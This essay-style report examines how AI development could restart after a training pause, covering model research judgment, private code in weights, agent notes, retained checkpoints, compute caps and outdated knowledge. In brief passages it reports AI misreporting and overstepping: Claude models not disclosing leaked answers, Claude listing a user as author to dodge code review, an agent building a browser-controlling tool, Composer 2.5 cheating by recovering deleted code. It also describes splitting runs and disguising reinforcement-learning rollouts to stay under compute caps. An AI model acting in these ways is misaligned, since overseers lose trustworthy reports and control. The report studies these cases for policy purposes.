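Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The researchers repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw similar failures, though that agent found better data and used its whole budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest models because the company limits their use for this kind of research.

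Claude Opus 4.8, the model that failed in both case studies, scored 0.84 on TasteVal. It was nearly as efficient as the best human experts at choosing experiments when it had a clear score to improve. In the case studies, it lacked the ability to decide what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. A restart would need less of this judgment than original research does, but would still need it when a large run behaved in a way that nobody had recorded.

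### Generalists and specialists

A plant pathology exercise gives a more favourable picture of what a model can do for people without specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired six PhD biologists with six experts in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on rice blast, a fungal disease. The other three were general microbiologists. Each pair used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical strain of the fungus resistant to an existing type of treatment.

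Each team had 16 hours. Independent experts graded the plans, and two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that producing such plans without AI would have taken 40 to 95 working days, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic thinks access to the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

With only six teams, chance could easily have produced this ranking. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the top two teams would both be generalists one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). The result is some evidence that the specialists had no large advantage, but very weak evidence that the generalists were better.

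No team worked without AI, so the exercise cannot show how much the model helped. The 72.5 days are the graders' estimate, and nobody measured how long a real team would take. Nobody carried out the plans, either. In Collins's study, laboratories could have good descriptions of a laser and still fail to build one. A plan for protecting crops could likewise fail in the field for reasons no grader would notice.

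The generalists had PhDs in a related field, and each had a partner who knew how to get good work out of a model. The nearest equivalent in a restart would be a team of experienced programmers and machine-learning researchers who had never trained a large model. The exercise gives some hope for such a team but is little evidence about how people with no technical background would do.

Other tests in the same assessment found Mythos 5 weak at open-ended ideas and too willing to accept the user's framing. It sometimes carried out a plan even after noticing a flaw in it. Specialists can guard against this by asking better questions. If a restart team wrongly blamed its data for an unstable run, its model might investigate the data extremely well while the real fault was in the network.

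### Whether the gap will last

Some people will take this evidence to mean that models will continue to lack judgment. Models learn what they can copy or what can be scored, and the most important judgments are hard to copy or score. The case studies fit this view, since two models from different companies failed in much the same way. So does a result from IdeaTaste, where models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models that might already have seen the papers. If Collins is right about collective knowledge, better models will still have this problem, because they do not belong to a research community and have nothing at stake in its decisions.

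The other reading is that each generation of models narrows the gap. Scores on TasteVal rose from 0.03 to 2.3 in a little over three years. Anthropic also saw better judgment from Mythos 5 in predicting which altered virus shells, of a type used in gene therapy, would assemble correctly. When Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data, several earlier models did worse than they had with no data, while Mythos 5 held steady. Knowing when to distrust data seems like the kind of judgment engineers find hard to write down.

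The narrowing seems real where a model can quickly find out whether it was right, but elsewhere the evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. That evidence also comes from models that their makers have since replaced, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their study with newer ones. Companies have not yet handed this work over to models. Kanke cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies that found no sign that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

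Judgment may improve with each new model, but a pause on training would stop new models from arriving, and the retained models would keep roughly the judgment they had when it began. If the recent trend on TasteVal continued, a pause that began six months later would leave behind models that needed only a quarter as much chip time on such tasks.

Better use of a fixed model might still help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 think for longer between experiments, it began to write down predictions and decide in advance when to stop a failing run. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, at 53% more cost, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true gain could be zero.

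## Models with access to a laboratory's private code

Much of what the leading laboratories know about training is in private code, design documents, staff messages and logs of past runs. A model can get this material in three ways. The laboratory can include it in the training data, so some of it ends up in the weights. An agent can read it while working, as a new employee would. Or an agent can keep notes on each session and read them at the start of the next.

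How much of this a restart team would have depends on what was lost during the pause. Staff will leave if the pause is long. A company might also close and delete its repository (the store of its code and every change made to it), or somebody might copy only a model's weights.

| Where the knowledge is | The staff leave | Somebody deletes the repository | Somebody copies only the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
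| In the weights, from training on private material | It stays, but goes out of date | Habits, settings and fragments of code remain; complete files probably don't | It goes with the copy |
| In the repository, which an agent reads | It stays, except for what only the staff knew | It disappears | It stays behind |
| In notes and logs | They stay, but nobody corrects their mistakes | They survive only if the company stored them elsewhere, and may refer to missing files | They stay behind |

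### Training on internal material

Google has published an unusually detailed account of the first method. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini for Google, a version of Gemini trained on about a trillion tokens of the company's internal material. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) had reported that the company already trained coding tools on logs of its engineers' edits, builds and reviews.

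The trillion tokens include much more than finished code. Some examples pair a reviewer's comment with the code before and after the author responded to it. Others follow an engineer's editing session from the moment a build failed until it worked again. The data also includes design documents, records of changes that made services faster, and timelines of what engineers searched for and read during a task. A model might infer from this material some of the judgment that engineers never wrote down.

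In September 2025, Google ran a blind trial with 29,000 of its developers, giving some the customised model and others the ordinary one. Versions based on Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly all the usage. Developers with the customised model needed 23% fewer iterations to get what they wanted, and about 17% more of the code they accepted survived into the final submission. These are relative changes, so a survival rate of 50% would rise to about 58%. The ordinary model needed more attempts to get Google's own build rules and imports right. Some developers who had the ordinary model complained that quality had dropped and looked for ways around the experiment.

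However, the customised model was only 4% to 5% better on Google's internal benchmarks. The trial also covered software development in general, so it doesn't show whether the model could restore a training pipeline.

Both groups used the models mainly as agents inside Google's coding software, where the models could edit several files and respond to test results. The gains are therefore probably a reasonable estimate of how much training on private data helps an agent that can already see the code. But Google also trained the customised model on logs of people using its internal coding tools, so some of the benefit may come from familiarity with those tools. Kini and colleagues did not compare the customised model with an ordinary model that had a good search system for internal documents, which would cost much less than training on them.

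Adding the knowledge was also difficult. Google first continued training a fully pretrained model, which lost much of its earlier ability. Its score on competitive programming fell from 16.6% to 1.3%, and on data science from 45.8% to 11.9%. Google then started from an earlier checkpoint and mixed in some of the original training data. This raised the scores to 12.0% and 39.0%, still below the ordinary model's. A laboratory that left this training until just before a pause would need the right checkpoint and data, and staff with time to make several attempts.

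Customised models may also be harder to find after a pause. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Google cannot release models trained on its own code. If other companies have the same rule, the models in public use when a pause begins will have the least private knowledge. The customised models will be on company servers, and a company that no longer trains models might see little reason to keep them.

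Some companies build a coding model for their own staff from the beginning. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes one with 92 billion weights that serves more than 100,000 developers at a large technology company. Such a model would preserve private information only if it learned from the developers' code, and it can serve them without doing so.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic is less specific than Google about its training data. It trained Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same weights, on public web pages, "public and private datasets" and text from other models. The private datasets could be licensed data, Anthropic's own files, or both.

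A commenter on an internet forum inferred that Fable 5 had probably learned from Anthropic's internal documents, because the company would then have another motive for restricting the model's help with frontier AI development, which is to keep it from revealing trade secrets. Anthropic says it restricts this help because it does not want to speed up developers who may have weaker safeguards. The restrictions make sense whether or not the commenter is right, so they are very little evidence about the training data.

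Anthropic's test of honesty on its internal infrastructure measures whether Claude admits having seen a leaked answer, not whether its weights contain private knowledge. Claude had to solve problems using read-only access to real internal systems. Anthropic deliberately made the access permissions unreliable so that the answers could leak, and sometimes told Claude not to use the tools that would expose them.

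Claude models that had seen leaked answers admitted it in the vast majority of cases when asked afterwards. They disclosed this less often in their original reports, especially when the instructions described using leaked answers as cheating. Even when told to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the cases where it had seen one.

The test shows that Claude can find private information by reading Anthropic's systems. It cannot show what Claude could answer without that access, and it seems to be designed on the assumption that Claude has to look the answers up. It also suggests that anyone testing what a retained model can recall about a lost pipeline should first remove every leftover copy of the code, because the model might find one and use it without mentioning it.

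### Reading the code while working

Anthropic's staff routinely have Claude work in the company's own code. Anthropic describes four sessions that it chose as typical, including one in which a researcher wanted to steer a model's behaviour in a new way. Claude read the existing steering code, built the extra tools, ran the experiment and reported the results. It also checked a description in the code and found that the description was wrong. An engineer who relied on that description without reading the code itself could have made a mistake.

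In another session, a product engineer was discussing changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software. Claude said confidently that one version did not include certain search programs, but the engineer knew that it did. The facts were available to Claude, but it took somebody familiar with the product to notice the error. After a long pause, a new team could have the whole repository and still miss mistakes like this.

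An agent can use a team's knowledge only if somebody has written it down where the agent can read it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a small team at OpenAI used agents to write about a million lines of code for an internal product, none of it by hand. The team learned that a decision left in a chat thread or in somebody's head "effectively doesn't exist" for an agent, so the team put more and more of its plans and decisions into the repository.

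The team first tried one large file of instructions, but it left less room for the task, and agents could not tell which rules still applied. The team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that pointed to design documents, plans and logs of decisions. Software checked that the documents were up to date and linked correctly, and an agent regularly looked for descriptions that no longer matched the code.

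A pause would remove one of these problems. If nobody changes the training code, documents that match it on the first day will still match it ten years later, although the chips and outside software it depends on will have changed. But an existing pipeline is harder to document than OpenAI's new product, because many of the decisions behind it are years old and some of the people who made them have already left. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't yet know how well a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

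Staff messages could fill some of the gaps. OpenAI has an agent that answers employees' questions about the company's data. It searches chat messages and documents for accounts of product launches and technical incidents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six-layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report that OpenAI's security team looks for leakers with a version of ChatGPT that can read staff messages and email. Neither system needs the messages to be in a model's training data. A restart team could search an old laboratory's messages in the same way if the laboratory had kept them.

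The data agent can also work out some things that people would otherwise have to explain in writing. Every day, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads the code that produces important data tables, works out what each table depends on and saves the result, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*. An agent could map an abandoned training pipeline in the same way, without help from anyone who built it. It would learn what each part does, but often not why the engineers rejected the alternatives.

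### Notes from earlier sessions

Notes can save an agent from finding the same information twice. In OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent*, a user asks how many people used ChatGPT's image generator each day over the past month. Without notes from earlier conversations, the agent was still working after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With notes showing which tables to use, it took 1 minute and 22 seconds. This is a single example that OpenAI chose to publish, so the typical saving may be much smaller.

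Some of the data agent's notes are corrections from employees. Those corrections would remain after the employees left, but nobody would be there to correct the agent's next mistake. Notes can also preserve bad habits. Claude once tried to avoid a second review of its code by recording a user as the author, following a rule it had written in its own notes. A later agent that read the same notes might try the same thing.

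Notes also help only if the agent checks them. Another Claude agent needed screenshots of a website and built a tool that could have taken control of the user's browser during a video meeting. Its notes already named a safer tool that the user preferred, but the agent found that entry only after building its own.

Despite these failures, notes have a practical advantage over weights because people can read them, correct them and give them to a different model. Before a pause, a laboratory could have its engineers check the agents' notes.

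### How much code the weights could hold

A large model has enough room in its weights for a training pipeline. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The amount memorised rose with the amount of training data until it levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models.

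At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could store

10^12 × 3.6 / 8 = 4.5 × 10^11 bytes, or 450 gigabytes.

If a line of code averages 40 bytes, ten million lines take up 0.4 gigabytes. A pipeline that long would be very large, more than a hundred times the size of Megatron-LM's core.

The figure of 3.6 bits depends on how researchers measure it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, measured using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from an experiment with random labels.

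| Estimate | Bits per weight | Capacity of a trillion weights | Share that ten million lines would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes | 0.09% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 250 gigabytes | 0.16% |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 98 gigabytes | 0.41% |

Even the lowest estimate leaves more than enough capacity. These are extrapolations, because the largest model Morris and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion weights, but the estimates would have to be more than 200 times too high before capacity became the limit.

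A model could not store everything a large company has written, though. Google's trillion tokens come to about four terabytes, at four bytes per token. Even compressed to a quarter of its size, that material would be more than twice what a trillion weights could hold at 3.6 bits each.

The private code also shares the model's limited capacity with everything else in the training data. Microsoft's model with about a trillion weights was trained on 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 120 terabytes of text. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise training data until they reach capacity, and that with more data they memorise less of each example and rely more on general patterns. A model would probably retain little of a pipeline that appeared once among 30 trillion tokens.

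### Reproducing code exactly

Repetition makes a text easier to memorise, but no fixed number of repeats guarantees an exact copy, because the number needed depends on the size of the model, among other things. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model with a trillion weights would need about 100 passes over Wikidata, a public database, to memorise all its facts. Facts are also easier to memorise than code in one respect, because a model can recall a date correctly without reproducing the sentence it came from.

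Common training practices make exact recall less likely. Anthropic and other developers remove duplicates from their training data. When Google trained its model on edits, it scored only the predictions of the changed lines, so training did less to make the model memorize the surrounding code.

A laboratory could deliberately train a model on its private code repeatedly. Ten million lines is about 100 million tokens, so 100 passes would be ten billion tokens, or 1% of what Google used. That might be enough for a model to learn much of the pipeline, though it could forget other abilities, as Google's did.

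Small errors would still add up. Suppose a file has 10,000 tokens, or about 1,000 lines, and the model gets each token right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a perfect copy is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. At 99.99% accuracy, it is about 37%. An agent could repair an error that stopped the program from running, but it would be much less likely to notice a wrong learning rate, because that would cause no error message.

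The most valuable private knowledge, a laboratory's conclusions from its experiments, may be easier to retrieve from a model than the code. These conclusions are often short, for example that a certain optimiser becomes unstable above a certain model size, and they are likely to appear many times in documents, code comments and discussions. A model that could not reproduce any complete file might still reproduce many of these conclusions, which would save a new team from repeating the experiments.

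The team would also need the model to recognise what it does not remember. Anthropic asked Claude for the exact command to run a program that was not in its training data. Mythos 5 never gave a confident wrong answer when it had no way to look up the right one. But in another test, where users referred to something missing, such as a file they had forgotten to attach, Mythos 5 responded as if it were there 18% of the time. A team that asked about a deleted design document could get an invented summary of it.

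### Keeping the repository

A memory stick can hold an exact copy of ten million lines of code, along with the history of changes, which often shows who made each one and why. If a laboratory keeps its repository, a model trained on the code adds fairly little, because any capable retained model can read the same files, including one from another company or even a public one.

The model mainly adds labour. Ten million lines of code are too many for a person to read, or for an agent to reread for every task, but an agent can search the code, explain it and test its explanation by running it. If the agent rewrites part of the code for new chips, it can check the new version against the original.

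Private training would still have some value. If Google's trial is a good guide, an agent already trained on a laboratory's conventions would need fewer attempts and write more code that lasted. That might save a restart team some weeks, but it would rarely decide whether the team succeeded.

Private knowledge in the weights matters much more to somebody who cannot get the repository, such as a government that has stolen a model. But a thief who can copy the weights without anyone noticing could copy the repository far more easily, unless the company guards its code better than its weights. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up a terabyte, 2,500 times as much as the ten million lines of code.

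The knowledge most at risk is whatever staff never recorded in the repository, messages or notes. A laboratory could look for these gaps before a pause by giving outside engineers the archive and a model and asking them to repeat a small training run. Staff would answer questions only when the engineers were stuck, and would add each answer to the archive.

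## Starting from a retained checkpoint

A company that lost its repository but kept a model's weights would still have the repository's most expensive product. Without knowing how to pretrain that model again, it could train the model further, change its size, or use its outputs to train another one.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Skill it still needs | How far it can exceed the starting model |
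|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | The weights and new text or code | A model of the same size that knows more | Choosing data, setting the learning rate, preventing forgetting | Mostly in subjects the new data covers |
| New post-training | The weights, tasks and a way to score answers | A more reliable assistant or agent | Designing tasks and rewards, keeping training stable | Often a long way on tasks the model sometimes gets right |
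| Enlarging | The weights, extra layers or units, and a lot of data | A bigger model | Most of what pretraining needs | Possibly far, but at a high cost |
| Pruning | The weights and some data | A smaller, cheaper model | Choosing what to remove | Usually not at all |
| Distillation | One model's outputs and another model to train | A model that imitates the first | Choosing questions and filtering answers | Rarely beyond the model it imitates |

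### The computation it saves

Developers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple rule:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to change the weights takes about four more.

Training a model that uses 100 billion weights per token on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twelve times a cap of 10^24. Training the finished model on 5% more tokens takes only 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the cap.

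That second run is legal only if the cap excludes computation from before the pause. *Keep the Future Human* would include it, so the total would be 1.26 × 10^25 and even a tiny correction to the model would break the cap. If the cap counted only new computation, a developer could double the model's training with twenty runs, each using 5% of the original training computation and staying under the cap. A rule could prevent this by adding up all the training a model has had since the pause began.

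Scher and colleagues would set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training for models that predate their treaty. For the model in this example, that is enough to train on about 167 billion tokens, less than 1% of its original data. Guthmann would allow a hundredth of the original computation each year, enough for 200 billion tokens.

European law, which regulates AI models but does not pause them, is much looser. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Here a third would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap. A model never counts as new when its original developer trains it further, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A pause that borrowed these definitions would let the best models keep improving.

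Reinforcement learning complicates the count because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. Generating them adds about two operations per weight per token, and an inspector could mistake it for ordinary inference. Cursor, which makes coding software, generated attempts for one of its models on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster.

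### Adding knowledge to a finished model

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale continued pretraining. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor trained it on a large dataset of mostly code, in passages of up to 32,000 tokens and later up to 256,000, and then on examples of particular coding tasks.

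Cursor also checked whether continued pretraining helped with later reinforcement learning. It gave three copies of a smaller model different amounts of continued pretraining, then put all three through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards. Three copies is a small sample, but the result suggests that a team cannot always make up for missing knowledge with more post-training.

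The owner of a retained model may not have everything its developers had. A checkpoint saved for resuming training includes the optimiser state, which records how each weight has recently been changing, but developers usually leave this out when they publish a model. AdamW, a common rule for updating weights, keeps two extra numbers per weight, which take up eight terabytes for a trillion weights at four bytes per number.

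A team can start with an empty optimiser state and make small updates until the state has built up again. This may disturb the model at first but rarely ruins it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the basis of K2.5, with Muon, whereas Cursor used AdamW for Composer 2, so Cursor could not simply have resumed from Moonshot's optimiser state. Composer 2 still improved greatly on its base, K2.5.

Forgetting is a more serious problem, as Google found when it trained Gemini on its internal code. Developers usually make the updates to a model very small by the end of pretraining. Further training with such small updates teaches the model little, but larger updates can damage what it already knows. To address this, Google started from an earlier checkpoint and reused some of the original training data, which is possible only if someone has kept them.

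Long pretraining may make a model harder to train further. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model. After the same kind of fine-tuning, a version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. This small loss in a small model does not show that a frontier model would stop learning, but it is a good reason to keep several checkpoints, because the one that performs best now may not be the best starting point for more training.

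### Reinforcement learning and the base model's limits

Reinforcement learning can make a retained model much better without teaching it new facts. It makes the model's successful attempts more likely, so it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

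If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds one time in a million, that chance falls to about 0.006%, so the model would hardly ever get a useful signal.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests how much of the gain from reinforcement learning the original model could already achieve. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved 23.5% of them on a single random attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, but the problems were easy and the model was very small.

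Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training often raises a model's success rate on the first attempt but not over many attempts, and some of the original model's rare solutions disappear. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal argument that this kind of training cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

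Cursor got a more encouraging result. During Composer 2's training, both its average score and the best score from several attempts improved. Cursor takes this as evidence that the model was finding solutions it could not reach before. But the best score would also improve if the model could already find a solution once in a thousand attempts and training raised that to once in ten, so the result doesn't rule out a ceiling.

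A team can sometimes get past the ceiling by starting with easier versions of a task, giving hints, or adding the missing knowledge through continued pretraining. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) points out that developers can measure and change how often a model succeeds. Doing that well takes expertise, because someone has to work out why every attempt fails.

I think inspectors judging breakout time should put little weight on whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or draws out existing ones. Either way, a model that completes a dangerous task nearly every time is much more useful than one that completes it once in a hundred attempts.

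### Changing a model's size

An engineer can enlarge a network without changing its answers by copying a unit and halving the strength of each copy's outgoing connections. Together, the two copies do what the original did. They then need slightly different weights, or training would keep them identical. Another way to enlarge a network is to add layers. In 2023, the South Korean company Upstage made SOLAR 10.7B from two copies of a 32-layer model. It removed eight layers from each copy, stacked the rest into a 48-layer model and continued pretraining.

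The extra capacity is useful only after more training. If the owner of the example model doubled the number of weights the model uses per token to 200 billion and trained it on 5 trillion tokens, the run would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is half the computation of the original run, but six times the cap. The team would also have to choose data and keep a large run stable, much as it would when training a model from scratch.

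Some additions take much less compute because they only make the model faster. For example, Cursor added new layers to Kimi K2.5 that predict several tokens ahead, and trained them to match the main model's predictions.

Pruning makes a trained model smaller. Engineers measure how much each part of the network contributes, remove the least useful parts, and retrain the rest to imitate the original. Nvidia used this method in 2024 to turn a model with 15 billion weights into models with 8 billion and 4 billion, using up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training each from scratch. A pruned model is usually a little worse than the original, but it needs fewer chips to run.

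### Learning from another model's outputs

Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, not its weights, so a developer can distil a model it can reach only through a public service. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of doing this to their models, though Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also build products on Chinese open models.

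A student model trained by distillation can become much better than it was at the start, but it seldom surpasses its teacher. During a pause, distillation could therefore spread the best retained model's abilities to other models more easily than it could produce a better model.

A model can sometimes learn from a better-informed version of itself. Harvey, a legal AI company, had the open-weight model GLM-5.2 review large collections of documents, then trained it on its own most thorough attempts. The share of grading criteria it met rose from 46.1% to 60.1%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a hint at the point where the model had made a mistake, then training the model to act as if it had seen the hint. Both methods required someone to know what a good attempt looked like.

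### What further training has cost

DeepSeek-R1 was an early example of how much reinforcement learning could add to an existing base model. DeepSeek put the cost of training it at $294,000. The training used about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with roughly 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3, the model it started from. The cost and chip-hour figures exclude earlier research and failed experiments. In a version trained with reinforcement learning alone, the score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

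Several companies have since built products on open-weight models that other developers trained.

| Product | Starting model | Further training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | 61.3% on Cursor's own coding test, up from 36.0% |
| Harvey Tenet | Kimi K3 | About 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months | Almost twice as many legal tasks fully completed |
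| Thomson-1.0-Large | Qwen3.5-397B | Three weeks on at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips, for under $450,000 | Average of 78.5% across many tests, up from 73.0% |

These gains are largest on the work each company trained for. Composer 2 scored 73.7% on a public coding test. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor ran the test, but 73.0% when Moonshot ran it. Harvey also reports a 20% improvement on contract tasks, but that is a gain of two percentage points on 50 tasks, equivalent to one extra task.

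*Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, gives the best picture of the full cost. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson model with no more than three dozen engineers and scientists. The whole effort cost about $40 million, of which the final run accounted for little more than 1%. Most of the money went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. A new team starting from a retained checkpoint would still have to pay for much of this learning.

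Chen and colleagues' model got much better at handling long documents, but its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9% and its factuality score from 76.2% to 73.7%, although they say they almost eliminated forgetting. Someone restarting AI development would care more about coding than about tax law, and would need different data and tasks.

Cursor's experience shows why the work still takes skill. A fast approximation in one low-precision calculation made training fail after about a hundred steps, though the same shortcut caused no trouble in another number format. At one point the model stopped using any tool except the terminal. Composer 2.5 later learned to cheat by recovering deleted code from leftover files. Cursor has published these problems, so a retained model could have information about them, but new training runs will produce others. Agents are still weak at this work. *AutoTrainess*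 (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that workflows written by people raised one agent's score on PostTrainBench only from 23.2% to 26.9%.

Further training can also use a lot of computation. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor spent 85% of Composer 2.5's computation on its own additional training. If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training of Kimi K2.5, Cursor used nearly six times as much computation as Moonshot. If Moonshot trained on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor used about 1.6 × 10^25, sixteen times the cap. A cap on new computation would stop a project like that, even though it began with somebody else's model.

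### The floor set by open weights

Anyone can already download a strong starting model. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model so far. Companies in the United States and Britain have built products on earlier Kimi models, so copies are outside Moonshot's control.

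A party that breaks a pause can start from the best open-weight model or the best private model it can get, whichever is better. Deleting private checkpoints still leaves the best open-weight model available. Even if governments agreed to delete open-weight models too, nobody could check every disk that might hold a copy.

Deletion could still matter because the best private models are some months ahead of the best open ones. Private archives may also include optimiser states, training data and earlier checkpoints, which make further training easier and are usually missing from open releases.

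The floor will probably keep rising until a pause begins. Moonshot has a commercial reason to release its weights, since other companies can then run the models on their own chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for Kimi K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity within three days. The floor could also rise during a pause if the rules let people fine-tune open models and publish the results. Thomson Reuters has already released the weights of a smaller Thomson model.

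### Training a larger successor

Making a retained model more capable is different from training a larger one. The old weights fit the old design, so a team that wants a much larger model must either enlarge the old one or start from random weights. Both require the full range of pretraining expertise.

After building two products on Kimi K2.5, Cursor chose to train a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceXAI, which supplied a cluster equivalent to a million H100 chips. The new model would use ten to twenty times as much computation as Cursor's earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. Cursor could reuse much of what it had learned about post-training, but Moonshot had done the pretraining for Kimi K2.5.

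A retained model can help a team train a new one even if the team doesn't start from its weights. The AI company Thinking Machines pretrained its own model, Inkling, but largely followed DeepSeek-V3's design and used Kimi K2.5 and other open models to write data for the first round of fine-tuning (Wu 2026, *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*). A restart team could use retained models in the same way, which would spare it many design decisions but not the large pretraining run.

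A violator who needs only a somewhat better version of an existing model could therefore do without most of the pretraining expertise that a pause would erode, while a lawful project that wants a much larger model would still need it.

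## How retained models go out of date

A retained model's weights do not change in storage, so after ten years it could still do what it could when the pause began, but the software and chips around it may have changed. The model also starts the pause slightly out of date, because its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, usually falls some months before its release. Current manuals and a machine for testing can make up for much of the model's outdated knowledge, and in some pauses little of that knowledge would become outdated.

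### Code for the wrong version

A model's output rarely shows that its knowledge is out of date. The model may call a function that a library no longer includes, recommend an abandoned library, or write low-level code for an older chip. A missing function usually causes an error at once. The other mistakes can produce code that works but runs slowly or is hard to maintain.

In *GitChameleon 2.0*, for example, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a plotting library. The model used a setting called "bw", which that version had replaced with two others.

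Their benchmark has 328 problems of this kind from 26 Python libraries. Each problem specifies a library version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version. The largest commercial models of the time solved only about half of the problems. Most of the versions came out between 2021 and 2023, so the models had probably seen code for them in training and were confusing one version with another. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) gives a likely reason: training data contains code for old and new versions side by side. This confusion would persist even if software stopped changing.

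Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 library changes that the models were unlikely to have seen, because developers made them after 2023. The models got a short note about each change and had to write example code that used it. On average, they used the new or changed function about 75% of the time, and only 43% of those examples ran. These averages imply that roughly a third of attempts produced working code. The models sometimes went back to the old function despite the note's instruction not to use it. Most of the models were small and old, such as CodeLlama, and they could not run their code to find mistakes.

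Conversely, a restart team might have to repair a pipeline that uses older software than the model was trained on. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a test for this, VersionExec, which moves programs back to older library versions and checks whether the model's code still runs. Plausible-looking code can fail this test, so a team should record the exact version of every library in its archive.

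### Code for unfamiliar chips

A library update often changes only a name or a setting, but a new chip can require reorganising the whole calculation. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Models' training data includes many years of public kernels for Nvidia's chips and far fewer for other designs.

*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) tested models on the same tasks for Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. With four attempts at each of the simpler tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 92% for Nvidia and 14% for Ascend. On harder tasks, the scores were 90% and 2%. Ascend chips were not new, so the gap reflects a shortage of training examples rather than the training cutoff. A chip designed after the cutoff would be at least as unfamiliar to the model.

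Some of the difficulty is in assembling the code rather than in the calculation. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) notes that an Ascend kernel needs several separate components in the right file structure, whereas Nvidia's and Google's tools can build a kernel directly from Python. Somebody can write a script to handle this.

How much the design changes also matters. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on successive instruction sets for Arm's general-purpose processors. SVE2 mostly added instructions to the earlier SVE, and the speed of the agents' code relative to expert code barely changed. SME2 introduced a new way of working, in which the chip holds blocks of a matrix in special storage, and the relative speed of code from three of the five models fell by more than half.

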